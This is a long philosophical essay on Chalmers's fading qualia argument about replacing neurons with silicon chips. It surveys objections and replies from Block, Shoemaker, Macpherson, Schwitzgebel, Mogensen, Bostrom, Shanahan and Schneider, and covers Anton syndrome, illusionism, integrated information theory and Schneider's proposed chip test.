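Chalmers bases his premise on "every case with which we are familiar", but nobody in those cases had a brain that was part silicon. Block shows why this matters with a theory he doesn't believe. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose propose that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that help give cells their shape. If they are right, everyone who has ever described an experience accurately had microtubules in their neurons. Joe has lost many of his, so Hameroff and Penrose should expect his introspection to be inaccurate. The accuracy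 of other people's introspection gives them no reason to expect otherwise.

Block suspects that experience depends on some other biological feature, perhaps the way neurons combine electrical and chemical signalling. His example is two neurons in the worm *C. elegans* that fire in response to a harsh touch, which makes the worm escape, but also help it sense its own body by releasing a chemical without firing. This shows that neurons don't work only by firing, but not that experience requires chemical signals. A chip that reproduced all the effects of the chemical could still replace a neuron in Chalmers's story.

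Chalmers claims only that the laws of nature rule Joe out. The philosopher Adam Pautz, whom Block cites, objects that we don't usually discover such laws just by considering how odd the alternative sounds. Block thinks this objection applies more strongly to Michael Tye, who defended a version of the argument in 2018 and, by Block's count, used "plausible" or a related word ten times. Chalmers at least appeals to how people's introspection works in practice.

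Chalmers and Block both compare these cases to a world that has just come into existence with false evidence of a past. Block says that in such a world, a text message reading "Just ran out of milk" would be misleading, because there was never any milk. He uses the example to show that something can be absurd without being impossible. Chalmers uses a world created five minutes ago to show that we need not take every logical possibility seriously.

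Both points are correct, but no serious theory predicts that the world began five minutes ago, whereas anyone who thinks that experience requires neurons and fades gradually as they are replaced should expect Joe to be mistaken. So how implausible his case is depends partly on the evidence for that theory.

### Shoemaker's argument from self-knowledge

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that if someone could lack an experience and still judge that they were having it, none of us could know that we have experiences. His argument concerns what he called ersatz states. Genuine pain normally results from damage to the body, makes people cry out or pull away, and leads them to judge that they are in pain. An ersatz pain would have the same causes and effects, including that judgment, but wouldn't feel like anything.

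*A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection* (Macpherson, 2010) extends the argument to zombies, the philosophers' term for beings that, like Robot, function normally but have no experience.

1. If zombies are possible, then ersatz states are possible.
2. If ersatz states are possible, then we don't know whether we have any experiences.
3. We do know that we have experiences.
4. So ersatz states are not possible.
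5. So zombies are not possible.

The second premise is the controversial one. Suppose you have a headache and judge that it hurts. You would have made the same judgment if the headache had been ersatz, so Shoemaker asks what right you have to assume that it isn't. Joe's case raises a similar doubt. If a mild twinge can leave a rational person convinced that his head is throbbing, your own worst headache might have been a twinge. Shoemaker concludes that ersatz states are logically impossible, which is a stronger claim than Chalmers's.

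One reply is that knowledge doesn't require certainty. You can know there is a table in front of you if your eyesight is reliable, even though people sometimes hallucinate tables. Perhaps you can know you are in pain in the same way, if your introspection is reliable.

Macpherson finds this unsatisfying, because you would then know you were in pain only if certain conditions held, and you might have no idea whether they did. She thinks she would know she was having an experience even if everyone else on Earth were a zombie and most introspection therefore went wrong. But she says she has not argued for this intuition, and those who don't share it can reject the second premise.

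### What Macpherson makes of Anton syndrome

Macpherson thinks Anton syndrome gives a reason to doubt Shoemaker's conclusion. She discusses H.S., the woman who took a comb for an exercise book. When her doctor covered his face with a black fan, H.S. said she could see his face but wasn't sure whether he was wearing glasses. He opened and shut a pair of scissors, and she guessed what they were. He then silently hid them under the table, but she still described the handles and blades and said she was seeing them.

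Macpherson suspects that H.S. had no visual experience and was unintentionally making up answers from what she heard and already knew. One of her reasons is that images alone don't make blind people think they can see. Teunisse and colleagues found that 82% of a group of people with Charles Bonnet syndrome always knew at once that their hallucinations were unreal. Also, if H.S. had visual experiences, they must have changed whenever the doctor made a noise or asked a leading question. Macpherson thinks a normal person would find this disturbing and mention it, but patients with Anton syndrome don't.

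This last argument is weak. Mental images often change in response to suggestion, and nobody finds this disturbing. If a novelist mentions on page ten that the doctor has a beard, most readers who were picturing him will add one. H.S. insisted that her sensations were visual and more than mental images, though she recognised that they were unlike normal sight. She may have been wrong about the kind of experience she had, but Macpherson has not shown that she experienced nothing.

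If Macpherson is right about H.S., people can sincerely claim to have an experience when there is none, which seems to threaten everyone's knowledge of their own experience. Macpherson avoids this threat by denying that H.S. really *judges* that she is having a visual experience. On her theory, a genuine introspective judgment about an experience contains that experience as a part. Without the experience, a person can only be in a different kind of state, which Macpherson calls a pseudo-judgment. A pseudo-judgment can lead the person to say the same words, and they can't tell by reflection that it isn't a genuine judgment.

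Macpherson thinks someone who has an experience can know that she has it, even though a zombie could not discover that it had none. Similarly, a sober person can often tell that he is sober, even though a very drunk person may be unable to tell that he is drunk. In her view, zombies are therefore possible if they make only pseudo-judgments about experience, and Shoemaker is right only that zombies making genuine judgments are impossible.

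Macpherson's examples do not clearly support this. Alcohol changes how the brain works, which helps to explain why the drunk person can't tell. Robot's brain works in the same way as the original person's, so nothing about how it works could explain why only the original person can tell. Macpherson explains this difference by saying that the experience is part of the original person's judgment. That may be true, but the example of the drunk person gives no reason to believe it.

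Macpherson's theory also doesn't obviously apply to Joe. He still has some experience, so he can genuinely judge that he does. His mistake is about what that experience is like. Macpherson describes an extended theory, on which nobody can judge that they are experiencing red unless they are, but she neither accepts nor rejects it. If the extended theory is right, Joe's claim to see bright red expresses a pseudo-judgment, like H.S.'s claim to see the hidden scissors.

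Joe would then be no exception to the principle that rational people judge their experience correctly, because he would not be judging it at all. Chalmers could keep the principle but could no longer use it to rule Joe out. He could still object that Joe is just as out of touch with his experience, whatever we call his state of mind. Macpherson suspects that little would change if she counted pseudo-judgments as a very different kind of judgment.

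Her theory still allows false denials. It doesn't guarantee that people will notice an experience they are having, or that they won't judge it to be absent.

### Do healthy people make the same mistake?

Schwitzgebel argues that healthy, rational people are often badly mistaken about their experience. Some people say that they constantly experience the feeling of their feet in their shoes, along with background sounds and a wide, detailed visual field. Others say that they experience only one or a few things at a time. He argues that the two groups are not just using words differently, and that their experiences differ less than their descriptions do. If he is right, at least one group is radically wrong about how much it experiences.

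This mistake is easy to understand. When you wonder whether you can feel your feet, you attend to them and feel them, and you may conclude that you felt them all along. In the same way, a child who opens the refrigerator to check the light might conclude that it is always on.

If experience is sparse, people who describe it as rich are wrong about most of what they claim to experience, even though they are thinking clearly. They would then resemble Joe more closely than any patient with Anton syndrome does. If experience is rich, people who call it sparse are denying experiences they have, which is the opposite of Joe's mistake. The disagreement doesn't show which group is wrong. There is some evidence that people overestimate the detail in their experience, such as the experiment in which they mistook letter-like shapes for real letters.

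But these mistakes are mostly about things people are not attending to. As soon as you think about your feet, you can feel them and are right about them, whereas Joe is wrong about a headache that has his full attention. Chalmers's rule already makes an exception for distraction, so someone could accept everything Schwitzgebel says about feet and still think Joe is impossible.

Schwitzgebel also discusses cases where people miss changes in things they seem to be attending to. In some experiments, a person doesn't notice that the stranger they are talking to has been swapped for someone else during a brief interruption. He admits it is hard to say exactly what the person was attending to, and that such cases involve unnoticed changes in experience only if experience is fairly rich. These cases may also be failures of memory, which would not make the person wrong about what they are seeing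 now.

He also replies that Joe can't notice the change because of how the thought experiment is set up. Philosophers similarly imagine a brain in a vat that receives exactly the signals it would get from a normal body. That brain could not discover the truth by looking more carefully, but we don't conclude that such a deception is absurd.

Mogensen also points out that, if Lamme's theory is right, people with healthy brains could have experiences they can't introspect. This would weaken Chalmers's view that experience and judgment stay closely connected. But these people would experience more than they think they do, whereas Joe experiences less, so they wouldn't be making Joe's mistake.

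### If everyone is wrong about experience

Illusionists, including Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish, think that everyone is wrong about one important aspect of experience. They accept that people see colours and suffer pain, but deny that these states have the private, indescribable qualities that introspection seems to reveal. They think people are so sure that such qualities exist because the brain misrepresents its own states.

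Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, calls the opposing view phenomenal realism: consciousness is real, and no armchair analysis in terms of thought, representation or function will capture it. Chalmers and Block disagree about Joe, but both are phenomenal realists.

Illusionists can reject Shoemaker's third premise if "experiences" means states with these special qualities. In their view no such states exist, so nobody can know that they have them. A common objection is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a liquid can seem to be water without being water, but anything that feels like pain *is* pain. Illusionists can reply that pain does hurt, and that people are mistaken only about what hurting involves. When pain "seems" to people to have a special inner quality, they are in a state that disposes them to believe it does,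 and that belief can be false.

H.S. would be a useful example for illusionists if Macpherson is right that she had no visual experience. It seemed to her that she was having one, and this would have been only an inclination to believe and say that she was. But if she had a mental image, as her doctors thought, her case doesn't help illusionists.

On the illusionist view, Joe is no more mistaken than the original person. Both wrongly believe that their experiences have special inner qualities, but Joe has not lost these qualities, because they never existed. He can still tell the shades of red apart, and his headache still bothers him and makes it hard to concentrate. Illusionists therefore agree with Chalmers that the chips would leave Joe no worse off, though they think that rational people are systematically wrong about the nature of experience. A patient with Anton syndrome makes the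 same mistake and also wrongly believes that he can see.

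## Could experience end during replacement without the subject ever being mistaken?

Block and Schwitzgebel answer Chalmers by arguing that someone like Joe is possible. Mogensen instead argues that the surgeon could start with a conscious person and finish with a machine that feels nothing, without ever producing a conscious person who, like Joe, is mistaken about his experience.

### Neither vivid nor faded

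Many words have no sharp boundary. If a man loses his hair one strand at a time, he ends up bald, but no single strand seems to make the difference, and for a while he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Philosophers call this vagueness. Mogensen thinks "brain activity" is vague too, because there is presumably no exact proportion of neurons that a system needs to count as a brain.

He then supposes that an experience is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is to H2O. So the same pattern in silicon would not be an experience, just as a different clear, drinkable liquid would not be water. On that assumption, the replacement goes as follows.

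1. At first the pattern in the person's head is clearly brain activity, and he clearly has a vivid experience of the basketball game.
2. The chips do what the neurons did, so the pattern stays the same. It never turns into the pattern for a faded experience, or for any other.
3. After many replacements, it is indeterminate whether the pattern still counts as brain activity. So it is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience. Since he clearly has no other experience, it is indeterminate whether he has any experience at all.
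4. Near the end, the pattern is clearly not brain activity, and he clearly has no experience.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze statue of anyone else.

A hypothetical case with just three acceptable precise definitions of "brain activity" helps explain why no conscious person ends up mistaken. One definition requires at least 70% of the parts to be neurons, another at least 50%, and the third at least 30%.

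| Neurons left | 70% rule | 50% rule | 30% rule | Does he have the vivid experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **60%** | No | Yes | Yes | Indeterminate |
| **40%** | No | No | Yes | Indeterminate, but further from true |
| **10%** | No | No | No | No |

Under two of the three rules, the man with 60% of his neurons left has the full vivid experience and is right to say so. Under the third, he has no experience, so he is not a conscious person who is wrong about it. None of the rules makes him someone who sees faded pink and calls it bright red. Experience fades only in the sense that "he has the vivid experience" becomes less true as more neurons are replaced.

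The man may still insist that he is definitely conscious, which isn't true. Mogensen doesn't see this as a problem, because anyone who denies that Robot is conscious already accepts that Robot will claim to be, and because Chalmers's rule about accurate introspection is a generalisation from people who were clearly conscious. That is a fair reading of the rule, but it narrows Mogensen's result. If beliefs depend only on how a system functions, the half-replaced man and Robot both have untrue beliefs about their experience, so Mogensen avoids only a mistake by someone who is clearly conscious.

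### The cost of borderline consciousness

Schwitzgebel's *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false* (2023) defends the kind of case Mogensen needs, in which experience is neither definitely present nor definitely absent. Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find this hard to accept. A very faint twinge is still an experience. If you try to imagine something between a faint twinge and nothing, you either imagine a fainter twinge or stop imagining anything.

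Mogensen replies that humans evolved from single-celled organisms by small steps. If consciousness has a sharp boundary, then somewhere in that history a conscious animal had parents that were not conscious, unless everything is conscious or nothing is. He adds that insisting consciousness can't have borderline cases comes close to assuming that it isn't brain activity, since brain activity obviously can have them.

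The argument from evolution is a good reason to take borderline consciousness seriously, but the borderline cases it suggests are simple creatures with very little going on in their minds. Mogensen's half-replaced man is on the border between experiencing nothing and experiencing a loud, colourful basketball game while having a headache. Someone could accept that simple creatures are borderline conscious and still find his case very strange.

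Awkwardly, each of the three rules also has a last step, at which vivid experience gives way to none. Under every rule, then, some neuron makes the difference, but which one depends on the rule. Some philosophers go further and hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. If they are right, losing one particular neuron ends the man's experience all at once, which is the outcome Chalmers dismissed as arbitrary.

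### Handwriting that grows fainter

Mogensen has a second argument for anyone who thinks there must be such a neuron. Suppose you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter until the page is blank, but the last sentence you manage to write still describes the socks as brightly colored.

An experience might work in the same way. Joe's experience represents bright red uniforms through something in his brain, as the sentence represents things through pencil marks. Replacing neurons might degrade whatever does the representing without changing what it represents. The uniforms would then keep looking bright red to him until too little was left to represent anything. His experience would end suddenly, but no more mysteriously than the sentence does.

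Mogensen also explains why Joe wouldn't notice the decay. If you try to examine your experience of a blue sky, you usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If people learn about their experiences mainly by attending to what those experiences represent, and Joe's experience still represents bright red, it is not surprising that he finds nothing wrong.

The analogy is a good answer to the objection that a sudden end would be arbitrary. It works less well for Joe's headache, because when you attend to a pain you seem to attend to the experience itself. It is also unclear what it would mean for an experience to decay this way. If the decay changes what it is like to be Joe, he fails to notice a change in his experience, though a smaller one than Chalmers described. If it doesn't, his experience is as vivid as ever, and only the underlying mechanism has changed.

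### What if the surgeon replaces vision first?

The case is harder for Mogensen if the surgeon starts with the neurons that carry visual information rather than replacing neurons at random. If experience requires neurons, Joe should then lose his sight but keep his hearing and his headache. He would not be a borderline case of blindness, because he would have no neurons for vision left.

Joe would then be clearly conscious, perfectly rational and blind without knowing it. That is the kind of mistake Mogensen set out to avoid.

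He blocks it with an assumption he calls neural holism. On this view, activity in the neurons for hearing is conscious only as part of a larger pattern that ties together activity across the brain. Joe's experience therefore always depends on whether the whole pattern counts as brain activity. If it does, he has the whole original experience, including the sight of the uniforms. If it doesn't, he has no experience, not even the headache. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, every part of his experience is indeterminate too.

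This doesn't imply that people with cortical blindness can't hear. The pattern in their remaining neurons contains no visual information and consists entirely of brain activity. In Joe's case, the chips still supply visual information, so the overall pattern is partly activity in silicon.

But the assumption has strange consequences. If enough of Joe's neurons remain for the activity of the whole system to clearly count as brain activity, he sees as vividly as ever, even though none of those neurons carries visual information. Someone who thinks silicon can't support experience by itself would then have to accept that it can do all the visual processing for an experience when enough living tissue is attached.

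Suppose instead that the visual chips make up so much of the system that it is indeterminate whether the whole counts as brain activity. Then it is also indeterminate whether Joe has a headache, even though the surgeon never touched the neurons for pain. Switching off the visual chips would disable part of the system yet make him more definitely conscious, because the remaining pattern would consist entirely of neurons, as in ordinary cortical blindness, and he would clearly have a headache again.

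One could also ask why the larger pattern is the one that counts. The neurons for hearing, pain and thought are still connected to one another, and together they could form a smaller pattern made only of neurons. If that smaller pattern is enough for experience, the subject could again be blind without noticing. Mogensen needs a reason why it isn't enough while it remains part of the larger one.

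He has reasons for a holist view. It would explain why your sights, sounds and pains at any moment belong to a single overall experience, and it fits well with Dehaene's global workspace theory. Chalmers would also have difficulty objecting, because he and the philosopher Tim Bayne have defended the holism of experience, with some caveats. Lamme's theory, on which the visual cortex can produce experience by itself, counts against holism, but it also counts against Chalmers's rule about introspection.

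The philosopher Geoffrey Lee argues against holism without relying on a theory like Lamme's. He thinks even the global workspace theory is compatible with experiences built up from separately conscious parts. Mogensen believes his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections, but he acknowledges that people can reject it without begging the question. For anyone who rejects it, his reply fails if the surgeon starts with vision.

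### Can a smooth equation produce a sudden loss?

Sebastián and Martínez (2024) defend sudden disappearance differently in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*. They think philosophers too readily assume that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. Many systems spend most of their time in or near a stable state, and a tiny change in conditions can make that state impossible, as when water freezes.

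Their example, which Mogensen describes, is the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here H is how vivid a person's experience is, and dH/dt is how fast that vividness is changing. L represents the number of active neurons, but it must be a rescaled measure rather than a simple count, because it can be negative in this equation.

Vividness stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. That happens when H is zero, meaning no experience. To find the other possibilities, divide by H, which leaves L + H² − H⁴ = 0. This is a quadratic equation in H², and its solutions are

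H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

Shocklab's *Combinations of Bifurcations*, a course page on the same equation, gives the same solutions. When L is between −0.25 and 0, the plus sign gives a stable state, to which vividness returns after a small disturbance. The minus sign gives a tipping point, below which vividness keeps falling to zero.

| L | Stable level of vividness | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
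| **−0.10** | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| **−0.20** | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| **−0.24** | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| **−0.25** | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| **−0.26** | None | None |

As neurons are lost, the two levels move towards each other. At L = −0.25 the square root is zero, so H² is ½ and both levels are about 0.71. Vividness can stay there, but any disturbance that lowers it will send it to zero. Below −0.25, 1 + 4L is negative and has no real square root, so vividness can settle only at zero. So in principle, losing one more neuron could take a person from fairly vivid experience to none.

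Putting that neuron back would not restore the experience. Team Ocean's *Subcritical Pitchfork Bifurcation*, a lecture slide on equations of this type, explains that such a system stays near zero until L has risen back to 0. This helps answer an objection Chalmers made in 1995. He argued that if one neuron could make the difference, someone could switch between the neuron and its replacement and make a whole field of experience blink on and off. On this model, the experience would disappear at the first switch and not return when the neuron was switched back. But then two brains with the same neurons, the same chips and the same functional organisation could differ in experience because of how many neurons each had in the past. That is hard to accept even for someone who thinks experience depends on what a brain is made of.

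Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this one. They say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. That may be enough to show that Chalmers can't rule out a sudden loss in advance, but it doesn't make one likely.

Mogensen also points out that vividness still falls continuously in this model, and that the model doesn't specify whether the fall is fast. The equation supports his point. If vividness starts at 0.71, it takes about 18 units of time to fall to half that level when L is −0.26, and about 164 when L is −0.2501. The fall is slower when the step past the threshold is smaller, and a single neuron among billions would be a very small step. The unit of time is also undefined, so it could be a millisecond or a year.

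If the fall were slow, the person would be in Joe's position, describing a weakening experience as vivid for as long as the fall lasted. Even before the threshold, the stable level drops from 0.94 to 0.71 as L goes from −0.10 to −0.25, and the person reports no change. So experience could end fairly abruptly in this model, but that would not prevent the subject from being mistaken.

The stability of a given level of vividness does change abruptly, but Mogensen thinks that stability, unlike temperature and brightness, is arguably not a magnitude. The model is therefore not a counterexample to Chalmers's observation that, in all known cases, a magnitude that depends on a continuous magnitude changes continuously with it. Sebastián and Martínez could say instead that a person is conscious only while some quantity is in a stable state. That quantity can't be vividness, because any vividness above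 zero is already experience, whether or not it is stable. Mogensen can't see what other quantity it could be.

### Less experience of the same quality

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests that replacement might reduce how much experience there is without changing what it is like. He starts with two identical brains in the same state of severe pain. He thinks they contain twice as much pain as one brain would, although neither brain's pain is any worse. If the second brain added no pain, he argues, creating it would do no harm as long as the first one existed.

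He then argues that the quantity need not be a whole number. For simplicity, he assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences. He imagines one with unreliable components. One component, for example, should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, but it follows this rule just 99% of the time. On a lucky run, every component happens to do the right thing. He then considers a series of such runs on computers with less and less reliable components, until the outputs are random. The last computer goes through the same states as the first, but only by chance, so it isn't running the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience stops at some exact degree of reliability, and he sees no reason for one part of the experience to disappear before another. He concludes that the quantity of the whole experience falls smoothly, so that a computer might have, say,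 0.85 of a mind.

If this happened to Joe, bright red would still look bright red to him. The quality of his experience would not change, so he would not be failing to notice a change in it. Bostrom admits it is puzzling how a pain could fall from 1 unit to 0.3 and feel just the same. He answers that there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people have it.

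Mogensen says this does not defeat Chalmers's argument, because Bostrom has to say what happens at the end of the series. If the quality of the experience remains through every step, Robot is conscious and Chalmers was right. If it remains through every step but the last, a vivid experience disappears suddenly, and Bostrom does not object to Chalmers's dismissal of that possibility.

Bostrom could reply that very little experience is left by then, so the last step removes almost nothing. Mogensen's handwriting example would support this reply, since there too something dwindles while its content stays the same. The objection therefore shows only that the proposal is incomplete.

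A more serious difficulty is that the quantity of experience falls in Bostrom's example because the components become unreliable. Chalmers's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace, so the example gives no reason to expect any loss from the replacement. Bostrom claims only to have weakened one argument for Chalmers's principle and allows that the principle may be plausible on other grounds.

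### Theories that let experience fade

Other opponents of Chalmers, including Schwitzgebel in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), accept that experience could fade while the person kept reporting that it was vivid.

Integrated information theory, which identifies experience with a physical system's structure of cause and effect, implies gradual fading for at least one kind of replacement. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, explains why. The theory's measure, Φ, depends heavily on feedback among a system's parts. A system without feedback can use more parts to do the same job as one with feedback, yet have a Φ of zero. The brain is full of feedback connections, whereas each transistor in an ordinary computer depends directly on only a few others, whatever program is running. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and the neuroscientist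 Christof Koch therefore believe that a computer simulating every neuron and synapse in a person's brain could behave exactly like that person and experience nothing.

Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, trace this to the way the theory defines information. It counts only causes and effects inside the system, not how the system responds to the outside world. They see this as a problem because it makes the use of consciousness mysterious. Whatever advantage consciousness gave our ancestors, creatures without it could have evolved to behave the same way.

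The theory doesn't favour neurons over silicon as such. If each neuron were replaced by its own chip, and physical connections between the chips preserved all the feedback, Φ might stay high and the theory might be consistent with Chalmers's view. Shanahan therefore changes the scenario so that tiny devices in the brain send each neuron's incoming signals to an external computer, which works out the neuron's response and sends it back. Once two connected neurons have both been moved to the computer, the connection between them becomes software too. Φ gradually falls to almost nothing, and at some point along the way there would be someone like Joe.

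Michael Cerullo argued in 2015 that the theory is vulnerable to the fading and dancing qualia arguments because it denies that the right computation is enough for experience. Its defenders can reply that strong evidence for the theory would also be a reason to accept that a case like Joe's is possible.

### The replaced theorist

Shanahan imagines that the patient is Tononi, and that nobody tells him about the procedure. "Twin Tononi", whose brain is now entirely simulated, still defends integrated information theory and insists that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan that reveals the simulation. He can refuse to believe the scan, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up his view that a simulated brain would have no experience.

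Twin Tononi would be unreasonable to reject the scan, since it is accurate. Shanahan thinks he would be very unlikely to deny being conscious, because Tononi and Koch call consciousness the one fact they are absolutely certain of. So he would give up his objection to simulated brains. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin is wrong and that nobody is there to be conscious.

This is uncomfortable for Tononi but is not evidence against his theory. The theory implies that Twin Tononi will say whatever a conscious Tononi would say in the same position, so it predicts that the twin will change his mind.

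In another version, Tononi's neurons can be switched back on. Somebody tortures Twin Tononi, who screams and begs for mercy. The experimenters then restore the biological brain and offer Tononi $10,000 to go through it again, promising to erase the memory before they switch him back. According to the theory, he would feel nothing. Shanahan suggests that even the theory's most dedicated supporter would refuse. He is probably right, but a refusal would prove little, because someone who was 95% sure of the theory would still face a 5% chance of being tortured and could sensibly turn down the money.

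Shanahan's best argument is about how Tononi knows that he is conscious. On Tononi's theory, he is conscious because his brain has high Φ. But he has never measured his Φ, and the fact that it is high does not help cause him to say "I am conscious". His twin has almost no Φ but says the same thing as a result of matching causes. Shanahan asks what entitles Tononi to claim knowledge that his twin lacks. Human brains don't calculate their own Φ, but a machine that could do so would have an answer, because a digital copy of it would correctly report that it was not conscious.

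This is Shoemaker's worry again, and Tononi could give Macpherson's reply that a conscious person can know something that an unconscious duplicate can't. But the worry is especially awkward for Tononi's theory, which starts from people's certainty about their own experience and implies that a system with almost no experience could sound just as certain.

Shanahan concedes that functionalists have a similar problem, because people don't observe their own functional organisation either. He responds by denying that "I am conscious" is a claim to knowledge. He compares the statement to the "Ta da!" a magician shouts as he steps out of a box, which nobody in the audience would ask him to prove. If Shanahan is right, Twin Tononi makes no mistake when he says that he is conscious. This response helps less with Joe, because he also says that two shades of red look different to him, and that claim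 about his experience can be false.

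## Could anyone detect a loss of experience after replacement?

We can't tell from what Twin Tononi says whether his experience has gone, since he would say the same things either way. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed looking for the loss earlier, by replacing a brain in small steps and asking the subject after each one whether anything is missing. The subject's answer can change only if a chip does something differently from the neurons it replaced, so the test depends on how closely a chip can copy neurons.

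### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that anything except a neuron could do a neuron's job. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) summarises her reasons. A signal's arrival time depends on the length of the fibres that carry it, and small differences in timing can have large effects. The neuron's membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond differently to different chemicals. Blood carries some of those chemicals to the neuron, and the supporting cells around the neuron also influence it. Many changes build up inside the cell without making it fire immediately.

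Nitric oxide signaling, for example, would be hard for a chip to copy. The gas passes freely through cell membranes and acts on structures inside, so one neuron can affect others nearby without a direct connection to them. A chip has no cell interior, so it would have to sense the gas and continuously calculate what the gas would have done to the old neuron, including any delayed effects. If the old neuron released nitric oxide, the chip would have to release it too.

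The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has raised a related difficulty about metabolism, the chemistry by which living cells get energy and maintain themselves. A neuron's metabolism overlaps with its signaling, so it isn't a separate power supply like a battery. For example, some neurons release ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells, as a signal to other neurons.

Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another biological neuron could match a neuron's inputs and outputs exactly. But Chalmers's argument may not require an exact match. Neurons are noisy, and a chip whose errors were no larger than a neuron's own random variation might be good enough. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry engineers could leave out by that standard, or whether small errors in billions of chips would add up.

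Even if Cao is right, Chalmers's principle could still be true, because it covers only what would happen if a silicon system matched the brain. But if real chips always leave out some of what neurons do, a patient can't use the principle to work out whether she would keep her experience.

Denying the principle itself would mean saying that living chemistry matters to experience even when a chip reproduces all of its effects on the rest of the brain. The philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Anil Seth come closer to this by arguing that consciousness requires a system that continually makes and maintains itself, as living things do. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of linking life and mind, but finds no developed explanation of why a system that doesn't maintain itself couldn't be conscious.

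Schwitzgebel also gives a reason to doubt that experience depends on the fine details of our neurons. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so other complex creatures have probably evolved somewhere, and some may plan and communicate as well as people do. It would be suspiciously lucky for us if only creatures with our biology were conscious. He admits that evolution might always produce something like our biology, and that his argument doesn't show that silicon chips can support experience.

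### What existing implants replace

People already use electronic devices that do some of the nervous system's work. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone and stimulates the auditory nerve, bypassing damaged hair cells in the inner ear. Experimental implants stimulate the visual cortex with electrodes, which can make blind people see spots of light. Experimental memory devices record activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, and stimulate it in patterns meant to improve recall.

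None of these devices is a functional isomorph of living tissue. A cochlear implant has at most about two dozen electrodes, while a healthy inner ear has thousands of hair cells, so the nerve receives a much cruder signal. The visual implant sends signals to the cortex and the memory device assists the hippocampus, but neither replaces the brain tissue it works with.

A woman with a cochlear implant who says that music sounds harsh is probably right about her experience, but the implant sends her auditory nerve cruder signals than hair cells would have. If living cells had sent the same crude signals, the music would presumably have sounded just as harsh, so her complaint doesn't show that electronics can't support experience. Nor would it show that they can if she said that music sounded exactly as it used to, because the living parts of her brain may be producing all of her experience.

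Chalmers's argument requires a device that matches the old part so well that everything the part affected, including what the patient complains about, goes on as before. So if she notices a change, the device is not the kind the argument requires.

### The chip test

Schneider proposed her test in the 2019 book *Artificial You*. She was concerned about people who might one day transfer their minds to silicon to live longer. If the result had no experience, the transfer would be a form of suicide. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, give two reasons for her worry. Carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter to life, so the difference might matter to consciousness too. People also do a lot of complicated processing unconsciously, as practised drivers do, so a chip might process information well without any experience.

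The test goes as follows.

1. A surgeon suppresses activity in a small part of the subject's brain and connects a chip that takes over its work.
2. The subject introspects. Is she as conscious as before, or has some part of her experience gone?
3. If she notices a loss, she reports it and the surgeon stops.
4. If she notices no loss, the surgeon moves on to the next part.
5. If the surgeon replaces the whole brain and she never notices a loss, Schneider takes this as good evidence that the chips support experience.

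Each replaced part must be smaller than anything that a theory under consideration treats as the basis of consciousness. Otherwise, replacing one part might remove all of the subject's experience, leaving nobody to notice the loss. Schneider would trust someone who had just had one small part replaced, but not a person with a fully silicon brain who claimed to be conscious.

The subject might also fail to notice a loss that other people could see. In *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik (2018) call it a "substitution failure" when a chip doesn't support the experience that the original part of the brain was responsible for. They expect the subject to report the failure or at least to behave oddly, as people with blindsight or unawareness of blindness do.

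| What happens | How Schneider would read it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **She says that something is missing** | The chip doesn't support that experience, or it has a fault | The chip sends unusual signals, and the living parts of her brain produce a different experience in response |
| **She says that nothing has changed, but behaves oddly** | Substitution failure that she hasn't noticed | She has lost an ability, and perhaps no experience that the chip should have supported |
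| **She says that nothing has changed and behaves normally** | The chip supports the experience | The chip sends the right signals whether or not it supports the experience |

A single failure would be weak evidence against silicon, because the engineers might have made a mistake. Schneider would begin to suspect silicon itself only after a long series of failures, and Schneider and Mandik say that even years of failure would not be conclusive.

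They suggest that a chip that didn't support experience would somehow signal the defect to other parts of the brain. They answer Chalmers that such a chip would therefore not be an isomorph of the neurons it replaced. But their comparison with unawareness of blindness weakens their argument. People with Anton syndrome walk into furniture because they have lost the use of visual information, and on Michel and colleagues' account they may get no error signal. A chip that supplied the usual input would produce no error signal either, and the subject would still be able to avoid furniture.

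### Who should believe the answers?

Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the chip test has an "audience problem". People who are sure that silicon can support experience don't need the test. Those who doubt it think a silicon brain might say "I'm conscious" when it isn't. They should have the same doubt about a subject whose brain is partly silicon, since a chip may be helping to produce her answer.

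Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with Schwitzgebel's crude model of introspection, to which they add that the introspecting part of the brain sends queries to the other parts. Suppose a chip has replaced the part responsible for thirst. When queried, it returns much the same reply as the old neurons would have, because engineers designed it to do the neurons' job. After careful reflection, the subject concludes that she still feels thirsty, and she would conclude this whether or not the chip supported any feeling of thirst. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but Udell and Schwitzgebel think the same problem would arise on a realistic account.

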